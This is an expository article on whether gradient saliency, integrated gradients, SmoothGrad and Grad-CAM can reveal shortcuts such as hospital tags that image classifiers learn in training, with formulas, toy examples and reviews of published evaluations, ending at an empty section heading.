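# Can saliency maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM detect shortcuts learned in training?

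## What a training-time shortcut is, and what it means to detect one

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "fractured" or "healthy". It computes a class score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until the scores fit the labels on thousands of pictures, so nobody writes the rule that turns pixels into scores. This rule can fit the labels for a bad reason, for instance because it depends on a stamp in the corner and ignores the thing pictured.

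Attribution maps, which mark the parts of a picture that affect a classifier's output, are often used to look for shortcuts. Researchers disagree about whether the maps reveal them. Some of the disagreement is about the maps themselves, but much of it arises because researchers mean different things by "detecting".

### Shortcuts, and the test sets that hide them

Suppose a team collects 2,000 wrist X-rays, half of them with fractures. All the fracture images come from a trauma hospital whose machines print a small tag in the corner, and all the healthy ones come from a clinic whose machines print nothing. A network can classify every training image correctly by predicting a fracture whenever the tag is present. The tag is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, so relying on it fails when the association is absent. At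 a hospital whose machines print no tags, this network would classify every wrist as healthy.

The usual check, testing the network on held-out images, does not reveal this shortcut. The team holds back 400 images at random, but these carry the tag in the same pattern as the rest, so the tag rule scores 100% on them too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy version of the problem. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similarly drawn pictures can show which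 rule the network learned.

A network can come to rely on the tag instead of the fracture because ordinary training minimises the average error on the training examples, and nothing in that objective marks one feature as the intended one. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that a network trained this way will favour the unintended feature when it is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn than the intended one. A printed tag is very easy to learn because it is identical in every image.

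What counts as a shortcut depends on the task, and deciding requires knowledge of the subject. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds do appear on water more often, so the correlation comes from the world and not from careless data collection. The background is still the wrong feature to use for classifying the bird, though it would be the right one for classifying the habitat. The survey also distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's use of it, and calls only the second a shortcut. Other authors apply the word to the cue itself, as in the definition above. The distinction matters more than the terminology, because a tag can appear in every fracture image without the network depending on it.

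### Gradients and attribution maps

If we brighten one pixel of the X-ray very slightly, the change in the fracture score divided by the change in brightness is approximately the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The derivatives for all the pixels together form the gradient. If one pixel has a derivative of 0.5 and another has 0.1, a tiny change in brightness at the first pixel moves the score five times as far as the same change at the second.

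An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an input for its part in the model's output, and usually appears as a heatmap over the image. Plain gradient saliency, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM all build their maps from gradients, but they differ in where they compute the gradients and how they combine them. Many authors call any such map a saliency map, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) does. In the narrower sense, which avoids some confusion, the term means only the plain gradient map.

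A map of this kind describes a mathematical property of the network. It is a further claim that this property shows what the network relied on, and Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) insist in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this needs its own justification. Justifying it is hard because nobody knows the right answer to compare a map with in a natural dataset.

### Two kinds of model, two kinds of image

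Experimenters get around this by planting the shortcut themselves. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a *shortcut model* on the result, and train a *clean model* on the same images without the mark. They then give each model both *marked* images, which contain the cue, and *unmarked* ones. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses this design, and most of the quantitative evidence fits the same four combinations of model and image type.

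What should a perfect map show in each cell? Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, wrote down an answer for a task with simple shapes, where the planted mark was a stripe:

| | Marked image | Unmarked image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | The object; nothing on the mark | The object |
| Shortcut model | The mark alone | The place where the mark would be, if the image belongs to the shortcut's class; otherwise the object |

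The top row is uncontroversial. If a map of the clean model highlights the mark, that is a false alarm, and a person who trusted the map would reject a sound model. The bottom left cell assumes that the network relies entirely on the tag. If the network used both the tag and the fracture line, the map should highlight both.

The bottom right cell is harder. In the X-ray example, a network that has learned only the tag rule classifies an untagged wrist as healthy *because* the corner is empty. A faithful map of that decision would highlight the empty corner, even though the image belongs to the other class. Cardozo and colleagues' ideal map would instead put all attribution on the object, which suits a network that has learned what the other classes look like and uses the mark only for one class. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that a model may legitimately base a decision on the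 absence of a mark. They therefore accept attribution anywhere the mark of *any* class could have appeared, and they criticise earlier evaluations for counting only the mark of the class in question.

### Confirming, discovering, flagging

Outside the laboratory, an auditor has one model and does not know which row of the table describes it. If the cue is unknown, the auditor cannot sort the images into columns either. So people use "detection" to mean three different jobs.

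- **Confirming** a suspected shortcut: the auditor already has the tag in mind and wants to know whether the model relies on it.
- **Discovering** an unsuspected shortcut: the auditor has no candidate and hopes that the maps will bring one to light.
- **Flagging** a compromised model: the auditor wants a verdict that something is wrong, with or without a name for the cue.

Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. Some earlier work demonstrated maps exposing shortcuts, while in other studies practitioners failed to find them. Adebayo and colleagues think much of this conflict comes from confusing the engineer's situation with that of someone who already suspects the tag.

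Confirming a suspected shortcut is easier than discovering one, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the map. The auditor can pick images that contain the tag, compute the map for the class associated with it, and look at the corner. Adebayo and colleagues recommend these steps, all of which require knowing the cue. To discover the shortcut, the auditor must come across a tagged image by luck, happen to choose the right class, and then recognise a bright patch in the corner as a defect rather than noise.

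An auditor may be very unlikely to inspect an image that contains the shortcut. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) planted patterns in a few training images. For a fixed pattern of random noise, one to three marked images were enough for networks to learn the association, in training sets of 50,000 images or more. If three images among 60,000 are marked, an auditor who inspects the maps of 100 randomly chosen training images has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a marked one. In the other 99.5% of cases, even a map that perfectly highlights the mark whenever it is present would not help.

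Flagging can in principle work without a marked image, provided that the shortcut has also changed the maps of unmarked images. Success on marked images is not evidence that this works, because it belongs to the other column of the table. Retraining alone can also change the maps. Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, trained a second clean model, a *control model*, in the same way as the first, and the two produced different maps even though neither had a shortcut. A difference between two models' maps is therefore suspicious only if it is larger than the difference retraining alone produces.

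A method can also flag a shortcut without discovering what it is. Cardozo and colleagues trained a second program to decide from a model's explanations whether the model had learned a shortcut. They concluded that explanations often contain information about a shortcut that people cannot perceive by looking at them. A hospital could use such a program to reject a bad model without learning what to remove from the data.

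Maps are best suited to confirming a suspected shortcut, but this can be done without them. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who knows the artefact in advance can compare the model's predictions on pairs of images with and without it. People turn to maps because they cannot list every possible artefact beforehand, so discovery is the more important job.

### Reliance first, maps second

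Experimenters have to establish what a model relies on before they can grade a map. Otherwise, if the map doesn't highlight the tag, they can't tell whether the method failed or the model ignores the tag.

An earlier published benchmark paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and wrongly assumed that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those images could reach high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone, or from both, so a map that highlighted the dog might well have been correct. They instead randomize the labels before adding the mark. If each label in a two-class task is kept or flipped on a coin toss, the original content of the picture doesn't predict the label, and the expected accuracy of a model that ignores the mark is at most 50%. A model that scores 95% on a reasonably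 large test set must therefore be using the mark.

A less drastic check is to add the cue and watch the answers. Adebayo and colleagues define a *spurious score* for this purpose. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class that the model picks for an unmarked image $x$, $x + c$ for the same image with the cue added, and $j$ for the shortcut's class. Then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big).$$

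The score is the share of unmarked images from other classes that the model reclassifies as the shortcut's class once the cue is added. Suppose the team takes 200 untagged X-rays that the network calls healthy and pastes the tag onto each. If the network then calls 180 of them fractured, the score is 180/200 = 0.90. Images that the network already called fractured without the tag are left out, because the tag cannot switch them to that class.

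Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85, and normal if its score stays below 0.1 for every class and every cue they planted. The network that scored 0.90 is therefore a shortcut model. One that moved 12 images (0.06) would count as normal for this cue, and one that moved 90 (0.45) would belong to neither group. The low limit for normal models matters because pasting anything onto a picture might disturb a classifier. If a normal model's predictions barely change when the cue is added, the disturbance alone doesn't explain the shortcut model's result. A normal model may still rely on cues that nobody tested.

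Yang and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the share of test images whose predicted probability for the target class rises by more than a threshold when the pattern is added. Their threshold is 0.1 for ten classes. An image counts if its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20, even though the predicted class may not have changed, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

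Accuracy gives a rougher check. In a worked example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a shortcut model scores 63% on a clean test set and 98% on a marked one, which is good evidence that it relies heavily on the marker. Accuracy on unmarked images alone is harder to interpret. Müller and colleagues trained networks on ImageNette, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection, with different planted cues. A faint camera-sensor pattern cut test accuracy from 87.2% to 40.4%, so those networks had plainly failed to learn the objects. With specks of dust as the cue, accuracy was 88.1%, no worse than without any cue, so networks trained with a cue can evidently still learn the intended features. Only a test with the cue added can show whether the dust also influenced them, because Yang and colleagues found networks whose accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed while their accuracy on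 marked images dropped sharply.

### Where the cue is, and whether anyone can see it

A shortcut can be *localised* to one region, like a tag, or *diffuse*, spread over the whole image. Of the cues that Müller and colleagues planted, the dust covers a few pixels, while the slight hue change and the sensor pattern affect the whole image. Networks have no particular difficulty learning diffuse cues. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, noise spread over the image generally produced higher spurious scores than small, concentrated patterns.

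A saliency map only ranks locations in an image, so it cannot show a cue that has no particular location, such as a colour shift. Zhou and colleagues' measure also fails for a cue that alters every pixel. It calculates the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the altered region, which in this case is 100% for any map, including a random one.

Shortcuts also differ in visibility, whether they are localised or diffuse. A person looking at the picture would notice a *visible* shortcut but not a *non-visible* one, though both change the pixels. Adebayo and colleagues planted a tag and a stripe as visible cues and a blurred background as a non-visible one. All three are localised, so a localised cue can still go unnoticed. The sensor pattern is both diffuse and nearly imperceptible. Visibility also comes in degrees, and Zhou and colleagues varied it by changing the font size of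 a watermark.

Most analyses of attribution maps examine one image at a time and assume that a person could see the cue, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). That assumption is harmless when the cue is a printed tag. But if the cue is a blurred background, a map could highlight the right region and the person reading it would still see only an ordinary background.

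## How the four methods compute a map, and what each can miss

Each of the four methods needs a trained network, one image and one class. The methods differ in where they take derivatives of the class score, and this determines which shortcuts their maps can show and on which images.

### Formulas and usual settings

Write $x$ for the image, $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$ and $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced plain gradient saliency for deep image classifiers by way of a linear model. There the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. The saliency map is therefore

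$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest magnitude. They use the score before the softmax, the last step that turns scores into probabilities, because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. The whole map takes a single backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust the weights.

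A derivative describes only tiny changes, which is a problem if the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the derivative is 0, so the gradient gives the input no credit for having raised the output. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

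$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The usual baseline image is black. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced steps approximates the integral. The attributions of all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called *completeness*, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps until this holds approximately. They also advise choosing a baseline image with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for almost all of $S_c(x)$.

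SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice and found that the derivatives at a single pixel swung sharply along the way. The network classified every intermediate image correctly. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the derivative at one point, and so they add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the resulting gradients:

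$$\hat M_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x + g_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

*SmoothGrad* suggests a noise level $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. Both settings come from judging the maps by eye. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of real images, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the speckle left in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples.

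Grad-CAM works deeper inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into stacks of *feature maps*, grids of numbers that record how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which they expect to offer the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail. They average the derivative of the class score over all $Z$ cells of each feature map to get one weight per map, add the maps up with these weights, and set negative totals to zero:

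$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

For VGG-16, a widely used network, $L$ is a 14 × 14 grid, and interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM partly by drawing a box around its brightest region and comparing this with the labelled object. The error rate was 56.5%, against 61.1% for boxes made from plain gradients on the same network. This is a poor test of whether a map can reveal a shortcut, because a map can score well by highlighting the object even if the network relies on something else. In a more relevant test, they covered patches of an image and recorded how much the network's score changed. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with those changes, averaged over 2,510 images, was 0.254, which is weak but higher than for the other methods they compared.

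### The same shortcut on opposite images

Reduce an image to two pixels. Pixel $x_1$ is the real signal, such as the fracture line, and $x_2$ is the mark, and each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The clean model's score for "fractured" is $x_1$. The shortcut model's score is

$$0.2\,x_1 + \min(1,\, 4x_2),$$

so the mark's contribution climbs steeply and stops at 1 once the mark has reached a quarter of its full brightness. If both models call an image fractured when the score exceeds 0.5, the shortcut model does so for every marked image and for no unmarked one. The table gives the attributions to $(x_1, x_2)$ on images that contain the real signal, with a black baseline image $(0, 0)$ and SmoothGrad noise of 0.15.

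| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, marked (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Clean model, unmarked (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Shortcut model, marked (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 1) |
| Shortcut model, unmarked (1, 0) | (0.2, 4) | (0.2, 3.8) | (0.2, 0) |

On the marked image, the gradient at the mark is zero because making a fully bright mark slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score. SmoothGrad also misses the mark, because the noise would have to lower the pixel from 1 to below 0.25, a drop of five standard deviations. Integrated gradients detects it because its path begins at black. The derivative is 4 over the first quarter of the path and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1, which is the mark's attribution. The two attributions add up to the score of 1.2. A sum with 10 steps would give the mark only 0.8,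 and the completeness check would show the missing 0.2. With 50 steps, the mark's attribution would be 0.96.

The results are reversed on the unmarked image. The mark's pixel is on the steep part of the function, so its derivative is 4. SmoothGrad gives about 3.8, because the noisy pixel stays below 0.25 in roughly 95% of samples. Integrated gradients gives zero, because it multiplies the average derivative by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value, which are equal here.

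An auditor who wants to confirm a suspected tag can compute integrated gradients on tagged images and plain gradients on untagged ones. The gradient seems the better choice for flagging a model without any marked images, although its success here depends on the shortcut model responding to even the faintest trace of a mark. If the contribution started to climb only at a brightness of 0.25 and reached 1 at 0.5, the gradient on the unmarked image would be 0, and SmoothGrad would give about 0.19, roughly what it gives the real signal. The gradient would also miss a mark of two pixels if the network responded to their product, as it might if it recognised a letter only from several strokes together. Changing one pixel from zero would have no effect while the other remained zero, so both derivatives would be zero on the unmarked image. Real tags have many pixels, and a network may not respond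 to them one at a time.

### Grad-CAM and the missing mark

Grad-CAM needs an example with feature maps. Let one 2 × 2 feature map respond to the object and another to the mark:

$$A^{\text{object}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{\text{mark}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The clean model weights the two maps by $(1, 0)$ and the shortcut model by $(0.2, 1)$. On the marked image this gives

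$$L_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{shortcut}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.4\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the mark dominates the shortcut model's map, as it should. On an unmarked image the mark's feature map contains only zeros. The clean model's map stays the same, and the shortcut model's map becomes 0.4 in the top right cell and 0 elsewhere. Software usually scales a map so that its maximum is 1 before displaying or comparing it, and after this step both models have the identical map

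$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

On an unmarked image, Grad-CAM multiplies the shortcut model's weight of 1 on the mark by an activation of zero. In this idealised case, comparing scaled Grad-CAM maps of unmarked images cannot identify the shortcut model. A real network's maps may still differ somewhat, because training on marked images can also change the features it uses to recognise the object.

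Grad-CAM can fail on marked images too. It takes its derivatives at the actual image, so a score that has levelled off gives the mark's feature map a weight of zero, just as the plain gradient gave the mark's pixel a value of zero. Averaging the derivatives over the grid can also hide the mark. If later layers give the lower left cell of the mark's map a derivative of 3 and the other three cells −1 each, the average is zero and the mark disappears from the result, even though its activation of 3 in that cell adds 9 to the score.

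Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so the auditor must also pick the right class. A tag that counts for "fractured" may count against "healthy", and the map for "healthy" would then leave it blank. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the signs of the gradients to highlight regions that count against a class.

### Marks that blend in, spread out or get lost in display

Integrated gradients gave the unmarked pixel an attribution of 0 because its value matched the baseline image. With a black mark, the marked pixel matches the baseline instead. Let $x_2 = 0$ now stand for black print in a white corner, and let the shortcut model's second term be $\min(1, 4(1 - x_2))$. On the marked image $(1, 0)$, the print gets an attribution of 0, although erasing it would lower the score from 1.2 to 0.2. On the unmarked image $(1, 1)$, the white corner gets −1. So when the mark has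 the same colour as the baseline image, integrated gradients detects the shortcut only on unmarked images.

This happens because the black baseline image already contains the mark, so the baseline scores 1. The recommended check for a near-zero baseline score would catch the problem in this example, but it may not help with a real network, which may respond differently to an entirely black picture than to black print on white. A white baseline would reveal black marks but hide white ones. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for any map that multiplies gradients by pixel values. If black is encoded as zero, such a map never highlights a black ball on a white background.

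Integrated gradients can miss a shortcut that affects the score only in combination with another cue. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. If $x_1$ is the fracture and $x_2$ a very bright tag, the tag gets no credit, even though removing it would lower the score from 1 to 0. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the features could be added, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective, though they had argued from a list of desirable properties that integrated gradients is the natural method of its kind. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn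 (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove that the method is unique under other sets of properties. These proofs concern how to divide a score and don't rule out cases like the tag above.

Grad-CAM's grid limits how small a cue it can isolate. On a 224 × 224 pixel picture, each of the 14 × 14 cells corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels. A speck of dust a few pixels wide is marked by at least one whole cell, and interpolation spreads the mark further. If the speck lies beside the fracture line, an auditor can't tell from the map whether the network used the speck or the fracture. The three pixel-level methods don't have this limit, though their noise can hide a small cue.

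A map can also mislead when the cue is diffuse, meaning that it isn't confined to one region. If a network's score is the average brightness of all $N$ pixels, every pixel has a derivative of $1/N$, so the gradient map is uniformly grey. Integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns each pixel $x_i/N$, so its map is a dimmed copy of the picture. On an X-ray the bright bone would stand out, and a reader could easily conclude that the network uses the bone when it responds only to overall exposure. The integrated gradients map would then be falsely reassuring, while the uniform gradient map would at least look odd.

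Some information disappears only after the method has done its work:

- **Scaling** each map to a maximum of 1 hides its overall strength. The gradient of the shortcut model on the marked image, $(0.2, 0)$, becomes $(1, 0)$, exactly the clean model's map. The same happens to integrated gradients on the unmarked image. The raw values differ by a factor of five, but an auditor with one model has no way of knowing what strength to expect.
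- **Absolute values** remove the direction of an effect, so a mark that counts for a class looks the same as one that counts against it. Keeping only the largest of three colour derivatives has a similar cost. A pixel with derivatives of +1 for red and −1 for blue responds to hue, one with +1 for both responds to brightness, and both get a value of 1.
- **Capping** limits extreme values. Smilkov and colleagues cap at the 99th percentile, since a few outliers can otherwise leave a map almost entirely black. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels about 500 pixels lie above that limit. A mark of 100 pixels with enormous gradients would then look no stronger than the other 400.

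Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, perhaps because the same object can be darker or lighter than its background. But the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

### Tests with scrambled weights and labels

A map that doesn't depend on what the network learned cannot reveal a learned shortcut. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

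Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, and the SmoothGrad maps changed substantially under shuffled labels. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights did. They look sharp and convincing, but so does the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after they randomised several blocks of layers, and rank correlations of absolute values stayed high. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The reason can be seen in a linear model with weights $w$ and a black baseline image, where the attribution of pixel $i$ is $w_i x_i$. Random weights therefore produce a noisy copy of the picture,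 and taking absolute values removes the random signs but leaves the copy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients once the last layer is random.

Grad-CAM's pass also depends partly on how similarity is measured. One measure Adebayo and colleagues used was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which rates how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical ones. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's SSIM values were among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation, even though the researchers judged Grad-CAM sensitive to the weights overall. Comparisons of models by the SSIM of their maps are therefore likely to be affected by the choice of measure.

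Later papers dispute how much the tests reveal about a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the data. In its experiments, each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and different networks were trained to attend to different objects. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did, and both highlighted the relevant object. On a picture of a single bird, by contrast, a trained network's map and a random network's map may both show the bird because there is little else to show. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the layer-by-layer procedure.

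The check is still used nevertheless. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of network and takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong place.

Passing the tests is at best a necessary condition for detecting shortcuts. The tests compare a working network with a ruined one, but an auditor has to distinguish two working networks that may differ only in their use of a tag. In the 2 × 2 example, Grad-CAM depends on the weights, since a negative weight on the object's feature map would blank the Grad-CAM map, but it still gives both models the same map on unmarked images. A method can also do poorly on the tests and still find a shortcut. Integrated gradients retains the outline of the input,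 yet it identified the mark exactly in the two-pixel example.

The 2018 paper also suggests that edges can cause false alarms. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced maps resembling the output of an edge detector when applied to a network with a single layer of random convolutional filters. Printed letters have sharp edges, so a clean model's map may highlight a tag simply because of those edges. An auditor should therefore also check how the tag appears in a control model's map.

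### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution methods can be no better than random guessing at showing whether a model depends on a feature. The theorem covers methods that are both complete, as defined above, and *linear*. A method is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions of the individual features, each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone. Integrated gradients has both properties. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

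In each of four one-feature models, the feature is a mark with the value 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline image. By completeness, the mark's attribution must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, whatever the output is at values in between.

| Output as a function of the mark | Attribution | Slope at the image |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(1, 4x_2)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $1 - \lvert 2x_2 - 1\rvert$ | 0 | −2 |
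| constant 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attribution of 1 is compatible with a model that reacts to small changes in the mark and with one that doesn't, and so is an attribution of 0. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this holds generally: for any attribution value and any behaviour of the model near the image, some model has both. It follows that for any rule that decides from the attribution alone,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

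A rule's sensitivity is its minimum probability of detecting dependence across all dependent models, and its specificity is its minimum probability of reporting no dependence across all independent ones. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1, which is no better than reporting dependence at random 90% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary in an interval around its actual value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Networks of reasonable size built from the common ReLU units satisfy this last assumption.

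Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to spurious features, using an X-ray watermark as the example, and define the task as telling whether *small* changes to the watermark's pixels affect the output. An auditor with a tagged image usually wants to know what would happen if the tag were absent. If the baseline image has the colour of the empty corner, removing the tag changes its pixels to their baseline values, so the first assumption fails. With that baseline, integrated gradients measures exactly the effect of removing the tag when the tag's effect simply adds to the object's. This is not guaranteed when the two interact, as the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example shows. The theorem also concerns the worst case over all models that a network could represent, and training produces only some of them.

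To see whether training helps, they trained 10 ordinary networks per dataset and took 20 test examples. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range in either direction to establish which ones mattered. On image data, integrated gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad were all close to random guessing, and ranges from 1% to 50% gave similar results. The plain gradient did poorly even though they prove it is reliable when the changes are small enough. But each feature was a single pixel, and the networks had no planted shortcut. A tag is a block of pixels with a strong joint effect, so these results don't predict how often a map would find one.

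They advise defining the question precisely and querying the model many times. The spurious score already does this for a suspected shortcut.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result: when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A shortcut is by definition correlated with the label, and usually with the real signal too, so equally accurate networks may rely on the shortcut and the signal in different proportions. Faithful maps will then differ between training runs, so some of the variation that retraining causes may not be a defect in the maps.

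### Highlighted features that don't predict the label

Suppose that a map correctly shows that a network uses the corner of the X-ray. The corner may still not be a shortcut. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple case of this. The label $z$ is either 1 or −1, and a disturbance $\eta$ contaminates the measurement of it:

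$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

Feature $x_2$ contains no information about the label on its own. But $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so a model that gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ weights of 1 and −1 always predicts the label correctly. A feature like $x_2$, which improves a prediction without being associated with the label, is called a *suppressor variable*. In an X-ray, it might be the brightness of an empty corner, which depends on the film's exposure and which the network subtracts from the brightness of the bone.

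The gradient of this model is $(1, -1)$, so its saliency map gives the two features equal importance. SmoothGrad gives the same values, because the gradient of a linear model is the same at every input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(x_1, -x_2)$, which is $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $z = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$. Ignoring the weaker attributions isn't a safe remedy, because the suppressor can have the larger weight. In Wilming and colleagues' general version, both features are noisy, and the best classifier's weight on $x_2$ is $c\,s_1/s_2$ times its weight on $x_1$ in absolute value, where $c$ is the correlation of the noise in the two features and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations. With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1 = 3s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature.

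Wilming and colleagues count attribution to a suppressor as an error because they define an important feature as one statistically associated with the label. If a map is meant to show what the model uses, the attribution is correct, because the model uses $x_2$. On either view, an auditor cannot identify a shortcut from attribution outside the object alone, because attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from cues such as watermarks, which do predict the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods with this property cannot be used to answer questions about confounding.

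It is unclear how often the problem arises in real images. In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that a wide range of methods assigned importance to suppressors, but it described the size of the effect in practice as hard to estimate. Its examples are linear and deliberately simple, and they don't include Grad-CAM.

Changing the corner and watching the output won't show whether the corner is a shortcut or a suppressor, because a model that subtracts the exposure also responds to the change. An auditor who has a candidate region can instead train a small classifier on that region of the training images alone. The classifier can predict the label if the region contains a shortcut, but not if it contains only a pure suppressor. Wilming and colleagues found that the methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all used statistics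 of the training data in a similar way, which none of the four methods here does. A pure suppressor may still deserve attention, because if another hospital's machines leave the corner black whatever the exposure, the subtraction no longer works and the network's accuracy can fall there too.

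## Tests of whether the map points at a planted mark

Experimenters who plant a mark know which pixels it covers, so they can grade an attribution map by checking whether its bright parts fall on those pixels. These tests mainly show whether a map can confirm a suspected shortcut, because the grader has to know where to look. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ask whether interpretable techniques can detect spurious correlations that accuracy on similar test images may not reveal.

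### Peak, share and overlap

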